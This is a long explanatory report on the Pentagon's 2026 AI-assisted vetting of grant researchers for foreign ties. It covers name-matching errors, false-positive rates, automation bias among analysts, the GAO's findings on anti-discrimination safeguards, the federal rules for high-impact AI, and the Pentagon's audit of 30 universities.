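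Once the program has matched records to a professor, it must identify the institutions in them. Chinese universities appear in papers under different translations, abbreviations and former names, and different universities can have similar names. Anming Hu worked for Beijing University of Technology, which is separate from Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons of National Defense.

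The two names are about 75% alike when compared letter by letter. She and her colleagues treat two affiliations as a match if they are more than 60% alike, so their rule would confuse these universities. They use the rule to compare authors, and a program that searches government lists should be stricter. But a very strict program will miss a listed university when a paper misspells its name or uses another translation. A table of each institution's known names and aliases would work better than any single cutoff, if someone keeps it up to date.

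The government has had trouble checking even the organizations it pays directly. GAO's *Research Security* (2024) found it challenging to determine whether federal research money had gone to foreign entities of concern. One reason, according to ExecutiveGov, is that government-wide databases lack common identifying information that would connect recipients with the lists of such entities. A co-author's employer is harder still to check, because it may have no record in any federal database.

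Dates are another source of error, and they matter because the decision matrix looks back five years. When Zhao and Chen examined 463 papers in detail, OpenAlex had the wrong publication year for 162 of them, or 35%. They don't say how far off the years were. A one-year error matters only near the edge of the five-year window, but even a correct year can be too vague. For a review in June 2026, the window opens in June 2021, and a record that gives only "2021" doesn't show whether the paper falls inside it.

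Web pages are often worse because many have no date, so a program may mistake an expired tie for a current one, as it might with Dr. Marsh's old post in Tianjin. Former intelligence officials and academics told Sternstein that AI's errors about the timing and nature of partnerships could also hide real espionage. That could happen if analysts spend their time on old visiting posts while a current arrangement waits for review.

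### Reading the acknowledgments

Most papers name their funders in a short paragraph near the end. A program has to extract each funder and grant number, and should also work out which author the money supported. Simple software searches for known names, while a language model can process the whole sentence, which helps when the wording is unusual.

Automated vetting can misidentify a funder from its abbreviation. "NSF" normally means the US National Science Foundation, but some authors write "NSF of China" for the National Natural Science Foundation of China. Software that matches only "NSF" would record Chinese government money as American. A language model should usually get this right, but it may still have trouble with an acknowledgment that lists five funders but not which author each one funded. If it assigns every grant to every author, it will wrongly attribute a co-author's Chinese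 funding to an American professor.

The model must also distinguish support for the paper from support for something the paper only mentions. The House committee apparently got this wrong with the paper on single-electron transistors. The Pentagon's new requirement to print grant numbers won't help with Chinese funders.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Finally, the program combines its findings and flags the cases above some threshold. Even a tool that seems accurate can produce mostly false flags, because researchers with undisclosed ties are probably a small minority.

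Suppose each of the 27,000 awards involves two researchers, for a total of 54,000, and 1% of them have an undisclosed tie. Suppose the tool catches 90% of those people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. All of these numbers except the 27,000 are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed tie | 486 | 54 | 540 |
| No undisclosed tie | 2,673 | 50,787 | 53,460 |
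| Total | 3,159 | 50,841 | 54,000 |

A flagged researcher is about 15 times as likely as the average researcher to have an undisclosed tie, but only 486 of the 3,159 flags, about 15%, are correct. Even some of the correct flags would be for people who forgot a form or ran out of space on one.

Even if the tool found all 540 real cases, the share of correct flags would rise only to 17%. Reducing the false-positive rate, the share of harmless researchers whom the tool flags, would have a much larger effect. The last column below assumes that an analyst spends four hours on each flag and works 2,000 hours a year.

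| False-positive rate | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Full-time analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,673 | 15% | 6.3 |
| 2% | 1,069 | 31% | 3.1 |
| 1% | 535 | 48% | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 53 | 90% | 1.1 |

At a rate of 5%, two people could not review all the flags in a year. At 1%, they could just about finish if they did nothing else. The table is somewhat optimistic because it assumes a 90% catch rate at every threshold, whereas a stricter threshold usually makes the tool miss more real ties.

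The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common undisclosed ties are, which nobody outside the Pentagon knows and the Pentagon may not know either. Almost half of the original tool's flags would be correct if 5% of researchers had an undisclosed tie, but only about 2% would be if 0.1% of researchers had one.

An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a fifth of the harmless researchers have names that are hard to match, and the tool wrongly flags 15% of them but only 2.5% of the others. The overall rate is 5%, but that fifth receives 60% of the false flags. The Pentagon should therefore ask for separate error rates on romanized Chinese and Korean names before it buys a tool.

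Continuous monitoring creates more chances for error because it repeats the test. If each yearly run wrongly flagged a random 5% of harmless researchers, 14% of them would be flagged at least once within three years. Many errors would probably recur for the same people, though, because causes such as a common name persist from year to year. The Pentagon's planned repository of risk reviews could help prevent these repeated errors if analysts record why they cleared someone and the software takes those reasons into account.

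### Do analysts correct the machine?

The Pentagon says its tools support human experts, so an analyst would presumably review a flag before anyone lost a grant. Whether this review removes most false flags depends on how much time analysts have, whether they can read the sources and how willing they are to overrule the software. Analysts may accept the software's suggestions too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They may also start dismissing flags without reading them if they see more than five false alarms for every real case.

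Even careful people can't always settle these questions. When She and colleagues had two native Chinese speakers judge whether the two authors in each of their 80 pairs were the same person, the judges agreed on 70 pairs and disagreed on four. One judge couldn't verify the remaining six, and the two resolved all ten by discussion. They could also read the original Chinese, an advantage many American reviewers would lack.

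DARPA's analysts decided that 89% of the cases they assessed in the earlier period needed no action. This is somewhat reassuring, since they were evidently willing to clear people. But they had compiled those files themselves, and it may be harder to clear someone whom software has already marked as a risk.

GAO treats multiple levels of review as one safeguard against discrimination, but none of the five agencies it examined, including the Pentagon, had assessed whether its safeguards worked. The Pentagon had also not fully documented how it handles allegations of improper foreign influence, and it did not comment on GAO's recommendations.

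The researcher is best placed to correct a false match, because they know whether a paper is theirs. But officials told GAO that universities usually answer allegations, because the universities hold the grants, and a university's research office may not know that a database has merged two chemists' records. At the National Institutes of Health, researchers can appeal without going through their university, but officials said that nobody had done so.

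Researchers can correct some of the underlying data. *OpenAlex* (2025) describes a form for requesting changes to an author profile, including removing someone else's publications. The form helps only if the researcher notices the error, and a vendor that copied the database earlier may keep using the old profile.

The Pentagon could measure automation bias directly by slipping files with deliberately false flags into the analysts' normal work and counting how many the analysts clear. It should also have them examine a random sample of researchers whom the tool did not flag. Otherwise, it would have no good way to discover people like the 54 whom the tool missed in the example.

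### What other agencies use

The best recent figures on screening come from reviews of small-business research proposals. In November 2026, GAO reported on checks by the Air Force, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. Over two fiscal years, these agencies examined more than 28,000 proposals and flagged more than 1,700 possible foreign risks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Flag More Than 1,700 Possible Foreign Risks in Research* (2026). They recorded the reviews in a mix of automated systems and spreadsheets.

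That is about 6 flags for every 100 proposals, close to the rate in the invented example. The similarity is a coincidence and doesn't show the example is realistic. One proposal may have several risks, and the reviews covered companies' owners, investors and debts as well as researchers' affiliations. GAO called the risks possible and did not establish how many were real, so the figures can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate. One case involved a researcher who was then a professor in China, and another involved a company that had not disclosed a foreign business entity.

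The Transportation Department has gone further than the Pentagon in its public use of AI. *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (Graham, October 2026) reported that the department was using AI to look for applicants' links to potential adversaries. The department is deepening its background checks on both the people and the organizations that apply for research grants. Its use of an AI tool does not show that the tool is accurate.

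The National Science Foundation has issued guidelines for its research security analytics and piloted a review process called TRUST, short for Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency. Applicants could learn from such guidelines which data the agency uses and who may act on a match. But GAO found that the foundation had not documented how it mitigates the risk from properly disclosed ties, although it had documented how it identifies and handles improper foreign influence. An applicant might therefore understand the screening and still not know what conditions the foundation would impose because of a disclosed tie.

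*Additional Actions Could Improve the Department's Pilot Vetting Process* (2026), from the Energy Department's Office of Inspector General, examines the office that reviews foreign influence on the department's research funding. The pilot is less like the Pentagon's plan than its name suggests, and the report doesn't mention AI. The auditors found that the office had enough resources and authority for its work. Its problems were mostly administrative. It had not finished moving its review procedures into a central electronic system, and it had not formally documented its training requirements or how it coordinated with the partners that help with reviews.

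According to GAO, the Energy Department assesses the risk of a funding opportunity before announcing it, then reviews proposals before selection and throughout each project. The department's experience suggests that adequately staffing a dedicated office is another way to make ongoing reviews possible.

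## April 2026: The dispute over human judgment, secrecy and discrimination

Three of the four outside experts in Sternstein's April 2026 story said that software should support human judgment, and the fourth did not argue for letting software decide alone. The Pentagon agreed, at least in principle. It told C4ISRNET that its tools "augment human expertise" and that its review process is "rigorous and fair". The disagreement was over how much software should do before a person looks at a case, and how much the researcher should be told.

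### How much should the software do?

David Cattler led the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for security clearances, until September 2025, and now runs a consultancy. He believes that the Pentagon has too many institutions and scientists to cover with its current methods, and that its analysts receive a flood of alerts, many of them duplicates. Automation "improves the signal within that noise", he said, and directs people to the cases that matter. He would still leave questions of context and intent to analysts.

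Scale is a weaker argument for using AI in a yearly check than in continuous monitoring. If one award takes four hours to review by hand, 54 full-time analysts could review all 27,000 awards once a year, which the Pentagon could afford. Weekly reviews would take about 2,800 analysts. Software can also merge duplicate alerts easily, but a tool with many false positives may add more useless alerts than it removes.

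Cattler's former agency also had an easier time matching records to people, because clearance applicants provide Social Security numbers, fingerprints and long questionnaires. A physics paper by "W. Wang" includes none of this information.

Jeffrey Stoff would limit the software to simpler tasks. He spent 18 years as a Chinese linguist and intelligence analyst and resigned in 2021, frustrated with research security. He told C4ISRNET that AI should do "unsophisticated, labor-intensive tasks", such as comparing the foreign organizations on disclosure forms with government blacklists. People would then check the results. He thinks the Pentagon still needs more experts in Chinese language and culture and in the details of research restrictions, because AI can't identify every harmful tie.

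The language part of this argument is weaker than it used to be, since current AI models read Chinese well. Knowing what a particular honorary title usually involves, or when a biography has left something out, is harder to automate. But under Stoff's division of labor, comparing disclosure forms with a blacklist would find only ties that researchers have disclosed, and a professor who is hiding a job in Wuhan will leave it off the form. Experts would have to search for undisclosed ties, and the Pentagon has not announced any plan to hire them.

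Someone who knew how physics journals work would probably have caught the House committee's mistake about the essay collection, but expertise in Chinese would not have prevented it.

It would probably be better to let software search more widely than Stoff suggests but treat whatever it finds as a lead. Before anyone contacts a university, an analyst who can read the original source should confirm that it concerns the right person and that the tie is current. This would require more analysts than the Pentagon now has, though far fewer than searching everything by hand.

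### Are the old assumptions in the software or in the rules?

Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities fears that vetting software will repeat the China Initiative's mistakes. He said that spotting a genuine risk takes "judgment, context and proportionality", which software should support, not replace. He pointed out that some of the AI's errors were "the same human mistakes" that had led to inaccurate charges.

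If people were already making these mistakes, leaving the final decision to a person is not enough to prevent them. An analyst who believes that coauthoring a paper proves close contact will approve a flag based on that belief. The analyst needs evidence that the software did not supply, such as the professor's own account of who did what.

Smith's criticism may apply even more to the Pentagon's decision matrix than to the software. The matrix can require mitigation because of a single joint paper, even if the two authors had little contact. Better software would apply this rule more consistently, but only the Pentagon can change it. Smith's members pay much of the cost of complying, so they have an interest in the matter, but that doesn't make the criticism less sound.

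Critics of automation tend to overlook that software is easier to test for bias than human analysts, who might notice that they were being tested. The Pentagon could run the same file through a program twice, once under a Chinese name and once under an English one, and compare the scores. This would show whether the name itself affects the score. To find out whether the program confuses people who share a name, the Pentagon would need real publication records with known authors.

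### What secrecy protects

Gisela Perez Kusakawa, executive director of the Asian American Scholar Forum, objected that the Pentagon had neither explained what data its tools would collect, use and share nor asked researchers for their views. She said this increased concern about ethnic profiling.

The Pentagon replied that it does not give specifics about its criteria and weighting, which did not answer her questions about data or consultation. The reply also overstated the Pentagon's secrecy. The public matrix contains the factors that reviewers must use, as Hogan Lovells noted, and DARPA had told university officials what kinds of records it searches.

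Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, because someone who knows exactly how a tool scores researchers can try to stay below its threshold. But the Pentagon could disclose some details without helping anyone evade the tool.

| What the Pentagon could disclose | Use to someone hiding a tie | Use to someone flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and thresholds | High: they show what will escape attention | Moderate |
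| Kinds of records searched | Low, since DARPA has already described many of them | Moderate: the researcher can correct errors in them |
| Error rates, including rates for Chinese names | Almost none | Moderate: they show how far to trust a flag |
| The evidence behind a flag, given only to the person concerned | Some: it reveals which record exposed the tie | Very high |

The evidence is the most difficult item. Suppose the software attributes another Wei Wang's paper to the chemist Wei Wang, and the Air Force tells him only that he appears to be affiliated with a listed university. He can deny the affiliation, but he can't explain the error because he doesn't know about the paper. If the Air Force gives him the paper's title, he can settle the matter with one email.

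If the tie is real, the same disclosure lets him see which web page revealed it, and he might ask the Chinese university to delete that page. The Pentagon can limit that risk by saving a copy first. It has a better reason to withhold evidence that comes from an informant or an intercepted message. Most of what automated vetting finds will probably come from publications and public websites, so secrecy about sources should be the exception.

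Leaving race out of the data does not rule out the profiling Kusakawa is concerned about, because names, degrees from Chinese universities and family connections can all stand in for ancestry. But even a tool that made no mistakes would probably flag more scientists born in China, because they are more likely to have former classmates and co-authors there. A difference in the number of flags is therefore not enough to prove discrimination.

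### The Pentagon's record on five safeguards

The best outside evidence on the Pentagon's claim of fairness is a January 2026 GAO audit (GAO-26-107544) requested by five House Democrats. The auditors identified five safeguards against discrimination in research security reviews and rated the five agencies that fund the most outside research. They did not evaluate the automated vetting that the Pentagon announced the same month.

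| Safeguard | Pentagon's rating | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent review process | Partly adopted | Written procedures for finding ties and mitigating risks, but only a draft policy on failures to disclose |
| Demographic data to check results | Not adopted | No plan to collect or use the data |
| Several levels of review | Fully adopted | Grant staff review a flagged proposal further, and universities can appeal |
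| Training in nondiscrimination | Partly adopted | Informal training, with a formal course in development |
| Public commitment by leaders | Not adopted | Support for international collaboration, but no explicit statement on discrimination |

Only NASA did worse overall. The National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation each fully adopted three of the five safeguards.

The Pentagon has a full rating for only one safeguard, human review, which its April statement emphasized. But having several reviewers protects a researcher only if at least one of them checks the underlying evidence. If the analyst, the grant officer and the official who hears the appeal all rely on the same incorrect profile, the second and third reviews add little protection.

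The Pentagon's lack of a final policy on failures to disclose may become a bigger problem once software starts looking for them and flags many more possible cases. In December 2020, GAO recommended that the Pentagon write down who handles such failures and how. The Pentagon agreed, but by August 2025 it still had only a draft.

Pentagon officials said they did not collect demographic data because the department lacked the staff to analyze it and would have to build new systems, and because researchers might worry about how reviewers would use the information. The last concern is reasonable, but the National Institutes of Health has a partial solution. Its researchers volunteer their race and ethnicity in a confidential profile, which the agency uses only for statistics and not for funding decisions.

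GAO noted that an April 2025 executive order may also limit the analysis agencies can do, even if they have the data. The order opposes disparate-impact liability, under which a policy can count as discriminatory because of its unequal effects, whatever its purpose. The Pentagon could still measure whether its software matches Chinese names less accurately than other names, because that would test the product and require no data on anyone's race.

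None of the five agencies had assessed their safeguards, and GAO recommended that all of them do so. The Pentagon did not comment. The Energy Department disagreed, saying it had designed its process to prevent discrimination. GAO replied that agencies can't know whether their processes are discriminatory without analyzing them. That reply also applies to the Pentagon's assurance in April that its reviews are fair.

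### What 657 health-research allegations show

The National Institutes of Health was the only one of the five agencies with usable data, so GAO analyzed its 657 allegations of improper foreign influence from 2017 to 2024. China was the country involved in 570 of them (87%). Most of the cases involved Asian researchers. Cases peaked in 2019 and then declined.

Among opened cases, the auditors found no significant racial difference in how often the agency found a serious violation, such as an undisclosed foreign grant or talent award, or in how often cases ended in resignation or termination. They concluded that the data did not indicate discrimination in the outcomes of these reviews.

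This is evidence against one kind of bias. If officials had opened cases against Asian researchers on much flimsier grounds, more of those cases would probably have come to nothing. But it is much weaker evidence about bias in whom officials chose to investigate. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 researchers, 10% of whom have a serious undisclosed tie. Officials pick 200 people at random from the first group and 50 from the second, and find 20 violations in the first and 5 in the second. The violation rate is 10% in both, but the first group receives four times as many penalties for the same conduct.

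The agency explained the imbalance by saying that the Chinese government was known to recruit Asian scientists in the United States. GAO also wrote that some Chinese programs may target researchers of Chinese ethnicity. If so, more allegations against those researchers could be justified. The data can't show whether the imbalance came from recruitment or from selective scrutiny, because they cover only accused researchers, not everyone with a foreign tie. They also record race but not national origin, so a Japanese American and a recent arrival from Beijing fall into the same category.

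GAO found that cases involving China were no more or less likely than others to end in a violation. But only 87 cases involved other countries, so a difference of ten percentage points could easily go undetected.

These allegations concerned biomedical research, and most began with the agency's own staff. The results can't be applied to a Pentagon tool, which might, for example, wrongly flag researchers with common Chinese names far more often. But the Pentagon could publish similar results after a year of automated vetting, preferably including the number of researchers screened as well as the number accused.

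### Does the law forbid a biased tool?

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provides the most specific protection. It requires agencies to carry out the research security measures it covers without acting to "target, stigmatize, or discriminate against individuals" because of race, ethnicity or national origin. But the text, reproduced in FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 19236*, applies only to policies and activities under "this part" of the law.

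The clause clearly covers software that performs the yearly check on malign talent programs, because the Department of War's *Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* cites the CHIPS Act as the basis for that check. But the Pentagon's rule on co-authors at listed universities also rests on the department's own 2023 policy and other authorities, so a government lawyer could argue that the clause doesn't cover it. GAO reads the clause more broadly, as covering agencies' research security policies in general.

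Rules against discrimination would still apply. The 2021 presidential memorandum NSPM-33 calls for research security policies consistent with civil rights law, and grant regulations direct agencies to follow the Constitution and the laws against discrimination. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination in programs that receive federal money, which includes most university research. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds the Pentagon directly.

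In 2026, the government proposed weakening one of the grant regulations. The National Women's Law Center (NWLC, 2026) objected that the proposal would remove a clarification about grant decisions related to protected characteristics such as race. Under the clarification, agencies are supposed to consider the stricter constitutional review that such decisions can face. The constitutional requirements would still apply without it, but grant officials would have one less reminder of them.

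Any of these rules would be hard to use against a tool that is merely inaccurate. Courts generally interpret Title VI itself and the equal protection guarantee as prohibiting intentional discrimination. A program that marks people down for being born in China would be vulnerable to a legal challenge, but one that confuses chemists named Wei Wang because the name is common might not be, unless officials knew about the problem and kept using the program for a discriminatory reason. The word "stigmatize" in the CHIPS Act could support a broader claim, but relying on it would be risky.

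### Thirty days to respond

The right to notice and appeal may help a falsely matched researcher more. Under the fiscal 2024 defense act, the Pentagon must notify a "proposer" of suspected noncompliance and allow at least 30 days to remedy it, according to AAU's *FY24 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (2023). The proposer can appeal a rejection based on a determination informed by the Section 1286 list.

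The proposer is normally the university. AAU's later summary describes notice to an "individual" suspected of knowingly engaging with a listed entity, so a professor may also be entitled to notice. Who receives notice matters because, according to people interviewed by GAO, institutions may put their relationship with a funding agency ahead of defending a researcher. One interviewee said that researchers often can't use their university's own appeals process effectively because they don't know enough about the accusation.

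The legal right to appeal also covers only part of the Pentagon's matrix, and a rejection might be based on one of the other twelve lists. The Pentagon's procedures partly fill this gap by letting universities appeal mitigation decisions, such as the removal of a scientist from a project. These appeals go to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office wrote the policy and ordered the automated vetting. The under secretary can correct a branch's mistake but is less likely to conclude that the software itself is unreliable.

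A false flag might harm a professor who never learns of it and so cannot appeal. A program manager with two equally good proposals could choose the one without a flag, and the losing professor would probably assume that the other proposal was scientifically better. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by withholding flags from program managers until an analyst had confirmed them.

### Which AI rules apply?

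The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025) sets the main rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. It requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, among other things, someone's civil rights or access to government programs. The memo's list of uses presumed to be high-impact does not include research grants, but its general definition seems broad enough to cover a tool that largely determines who gets them.

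If it does, the Pentagon must test the tool before using it and assess its likely effect on privacy and civil rights. Someone who did not help develop the tool must review that assessment. The Pentagon must also monitor the tool for problems such as unlawful discrimination and, where appropriate, give people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. These measures would meet many of Kusakawa and Smith's objections, but whether they apply depends on how the Pentagon builds and uses the tool.

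| Type of tool | Do the high-impact safeguards apply? |
|---|---|
| A program that compares names with lists using only fixed rules | No, because the memo does not count it as AI |
| A language model whose flags largely decide who gets funding | Probably |
| The same model, with analysts who reach their own conclusions | Unclear |
| Any AI that forms part of a national security system | No, because separate rules apply |

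AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding a human reviewer does not by itself remove the safeguards. The Pentagon could argue that the analyst's judgment, not the software's flag, is the principal basis for a decision. That argument would be convincing if analysts often overruled the flags, but much less so if they almost always accepted them.

Small, short pilot programs can be exempt from the safeguards, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements that would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. According to CDAO's *Statement on DoD 2024* (2024), the head of the Pentagon's AI office was also its chief AI officer, and the Pentagon had issued no waivers under the previous version of the rules. If that person still holds both roles, the official whose office is choosing the vetting tool could also excuse it from the safeguards. Agencies normally have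 to publish a summary of each waiver, but the Pentagon does not have to publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses.

The exemption for national security systems may matter most. Govinfo's *Applicability to national security systems* defines these as systems that involve intelligence activities, military command, weapons or codebreaking, or that are critical to directly carrying out a military or intelligence mission. The AI memo uses the version in CustomsMobile's *44 USC 3552*, which also includes systems that are always protected as classified. Routine administrative software, such as payroll, does not qualify as critical to a mission.

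The tool could fall outside the ordinary AI rules if the Pentagon connects it to intelligence work or runs it entirely inside a classified system, even though the researchers and their papers are unclassified. Checking grant applications against public records looks more like administration than a military mission, but the exception for routine software covers only the mission category, so it would not apply in either case.

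In June 2026 President Trump replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for new rules on AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September. The new rules are to follow the ordinary ones as far as is appropriate. The memorandum prohibits unlawful surveillance and requires respect for civil liberties. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for both but gives nobody a right to sue.

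The privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's civil-liberties language as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, wrote in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays by him and Nguyen, that there was more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admitted, but he doubted that people would trust this administration to carry it out. Whichever view is right, an accountable commander is of limited use to a professor who needs to see the evidence behind a flag.

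### Do Chinese AI researchers stay away?

Kusakawa also warned that the United States should welcome talented researchers, especially in AI, and encourage them to settle there. Cattler, too, said the goal "cannot be to close the U.S. research system altogether". C4ISRNET gave two sets of figures on the subject, both based on authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

The first, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, follows about 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87% were still in the United States. The second, from *The Economist*, covers NeurIPS authors educated in China. About 30% of them were still in China in 2019, compared with 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025.

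The two findings are compatible, since the United States can keep most of the researchers it already has while attracting a smaller share of new ones. But the second finding doesn't show that fewer people are leaving China. The share of Chinese-educated authors outside the country fell from about 70% to 32%, and the number outside would have stayed the same if the total grew 2.2-fold. That is quite possible, because the conference has grown enormously since 2019. "Outside China" also includes Britain, Singapore and other countries as well as the United States.

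The figures also cannot show why researchers stayed in China. Chinese universities and AI companies have become much better places to work, and American visas, the pandemic and the China Initiative may all have influenced their decisions. The Pentagon announced its plan in January 2026, so the plan cannot have caused any of the change up to 2025.

Figures on conference authors are also a poor measure of the effect on the Pentagon's own research. An AI professor who dislikes the vetting can stay in California and seek funding from a company or another agency, and would still appear in both sets of figures as someone the United States had kept. A better measure would be whether researchers of Chinese origin stop applying for Pentagon grants, but the Pentagon has no plans to collect the demographic data that would help show this.

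## August to December 2026: Audits of 30 universities

In the summer of 2026, the Pentagon shifted its attention from individual researchers to their universities. It ordered 30 universities to look for ties to the foreign institutions on its Section 1286 list, which it had enlarged less than four weeks earlier.

### The list of 130 institutions

The Pentagon released the current list on 23 July 2026. It includes 88 institutions in China, 33 in Russia, 9 in Iran and none in North Korea. Its official title refers to fiscal 2025, which is probably why DefenseScoop's *Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries* dated it to 2025.

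More than 25 institutions are new to the Pentagon's list, according to a notice that the University of Illinois sent its researchers. They include Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's most prestigious civilian universities. *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) pointed out that the list had long included military academies and universities close to the arms industry, so adding civilian universities could affect many more scientific partnerships.

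The Pentagon can list an institution only if it concludes that the institution meets criteria set by Congress, such as malicious practices or military direction. In its announcement, the Department of War said it had "confirmed" that all 130 institutions engage in activities that make the misappropriation of US-funded research more likely. DefenseScoop paraphrased this as a stronger claim, that the Pentagon had found the institutions to be misappropriating technology. But a university could be listed for its links to an intelligence service without having taken anything from an American laboratory. The Pentagon did not publish its evidence against individual institutions, so outsiders can't check why Fudan is on the list and some comparable university isn't.

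China's Commerce Ministry said it "strongly deplores and firmly opposes" the additions and accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far.

The Pentagon updates the list at least once a year, and members of Congress can press for additions. On 14 October, John Moolenaar asked the Pentagon to add 14 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 62 laboratories, 58 universities and 22 talent programs, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (2026). If all the institutions were new, the list would roughly double. But the committee's 2025 report also mentioned 58 universities that China's defense-industry regulator helps to run. If these are the same ones, at least two of them, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Sun Yat-sen, are already on the list.

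Moolenaar also asked the Pentagon to bar anyone who receives money from the China Scholarship Council, a Chinese government body that pays for study abroad, from Pentagon-funded research. This would extend the screening to graduate students, most of whom are not covered individuals and don't file disclosure forms with the Pentagon.

### Mistakes in the list itself

Any vetting tool will have to compare names with this list, and the Department of War's published version contains errors that could mislead the tool. It misspells Hangzhou Dianzi University as "Hangzhao" and Xi'an Jiaotong University as "Jiatong". In the native-name column, the entry for the Air Force Command College is four characters that mean "institution code", apparently a column heading copied from a spreadsheet. A person who reads Chinese would notice the mistake at once, but a program that searched Chinese web pages for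 those characters might return college admissions notices from all over the country.

One alias could do more harm. The list gives "Xi'an University of Technology" as another name for Xi'an Technological University, but that is the English name of a different university in the same city, which is not on the list. Software that relied on the English alias would flag an American professor for a paper with someone at the unlisted university. Software could avoid this mistake by comparing the Chinese characters in the entry, which are correct.

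A programmer would have to decide which institutes the entry for the Chinese Academy of Sciences covers. It reads "Chinese Academy of Sciences and select affiliates" and names ten of them, although the academy has about a hundred institutes. The entry could cover the whole academy, but then there was little need to name the ten. If it covers only those ten and the academy's headquarters, a co-author at another institute should not trigger mitigation. Moolenaar has asked to add 14 institutes, which suggests that he, at least, doesn't think the present wording covers them.

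The update left the outdated list of foreign talent programs unchanged.

### What the universities had to examine

On Monday 17 August the Pentagon announced it had sent formal notices to 30 academic institutions, telling them to review their academic, financial and research collaborations with institutions on the list and with organizations linked to "rebranded" Confucius Institutes. Confucius Institutes were Chinese-funded language and culture centers, many on American campuses. Nearly all the American ones had closed by 2023, after Congress restricted federal money for their host universities, but some universities kept receiving support from their former Chinese partners, according to Military Times.

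The Department of War gave the universities until 31 August to complete the audit, assess whether sensitive or export-controlled research had been exposed, put mitigation plans in place, and report back. Mitigation could mean ending partnerships. The universities' eligibility for future federal research funding depended on meeting these requirements.

The threat was unusually broad because the order referred to federal research funding in general, which would include grants from the National Institutes of Health. The ban on research with listed institutions restricts only the Pentagon's own money. Braverman, Schroeder and Tom (2026), in *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations*, advised universities to establish the legal authority for the request, including whether it rested on the order itself or on the terms of an existing grant. The three are lawyers whose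 firm sells this kind of advice, but the question was sensible to ask before handing over records.

The deadline was also tight. It fell 39 days after the Pentagon published the enlarged list, and a university that first learned of the audit from the announcement had two weeks. Two weeks is enough time to search a central database of contracts, but very little to ask every department at a large university about visiting scholars, informal projects and honorary posts.

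### Which 30, and why?

The Pentagon did not name the universities. A US official gave DefenseScoop the full list on the day of the announcement, and an official who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press confirmed that Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins were included. The table separates the seven universities that the Pentagon later praised from the rest.

| Group | Universities |
|---|---|
| Praised in October | Oklahoma State, Penn State, North Carolina (Chapel Hill), South Carolina, Southern California, Texas (Austin), Virginia Tech |
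| The other 23 | Berkeley, Bryant, Cincinnati, Cornell, Delaware, Drake, Duke, Emory, Georgetown, Harvard, Illinois (Urbana-Champaign), Illinois Institute of Technology, Johns Hopkins, Minnesota, MIT, New York University, Northeastern State (Oklahoma), Portland State, Southern Illinois (Carbondale), Stony Brook, UC Los Angeles, UC San Diego, Worcester Polytechnic |

Neither the official nor the Pentagon explained the choice to DefenseScoop. Physics World noted that the Trump administration had been criticizing prominent universities over other matters, such as antisemitism and diversity programs, and was especially hostile toward Harvard. That might help explain why Harvard was chosen, but it doesn't explain the choice of Drake or Northeastern State in Tahlequah.

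A better clue to how the Pentagon chose the 30 universities is that many had already appeared in investigations by the House Select Committee on China, according to the committee's *Moolenaar: Pentagon Right to Order National Security Audits* (2026). The 30 include Duke, whose joint laboratory with a Chinese defense university was one of the committee's main cases. But Rutgers and Brown aren't on the list, although the committee's 2025 report described papers from both, so the Pentagon can't simply have copied the names from that report.

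The names DefenseScoop published form three alphabetical runs, of 5, 12 and 13 universities, which suggests that someone had put them into groups. All seven universities praised in October come from the first two runs. If the Pentagon had picked seven of the 30 at random, the chance of missing the third run entirely would be only about 1%. One possible explanation is that the Pentagon sorted the universities by how serious it thought their ties were, and those in the third run had little to end. This is a guess from a pattern that is easy to see after the fact, and the groups could just as well reflect when the notices went out.

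In his October letter, Moolenaar said the Pentagon had notified the 30 universities of "identified risks", so it probably had particular ties in mind before it wrote to them. It could have found those ties through the committee's published data, the spot checks that the January order required, ordinary intelligence work or automated screening. The August announcement doesn't mention automated screening, and neither it nor the official's list contains evidence that software picked the universities.

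### "Without any evidence"

Sarah Spreitzer, a vice president at the American Council on Education, which represents college and university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without offering evidence. *Pentagon pushes 'zero tolerance' audit on foreign university partnerships* (Hollingsworth, 2026) also reported her worry that universities would have to answer for partnerships formed before the list existed. Spreitzer said that the council had helped develop the first version of the list during Trump's first term, and that most of its members had since moved away from partnerships with the institutions on it.

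She was right about the evidence, because the Pentagon accused no university of any particular act, even though its under secretary, Emil Michael, spoke of "zero tolerance for academic partnerships that compromise our national security". The Pentagon left the universities' names out of its announcement, but an official gave them to a reporter, which put 30 universities under public suspicion for reasons nobody had stated. Moolenaar's committee added that some universities had obscured relationships or misled investigators, but did not name them in its statement.

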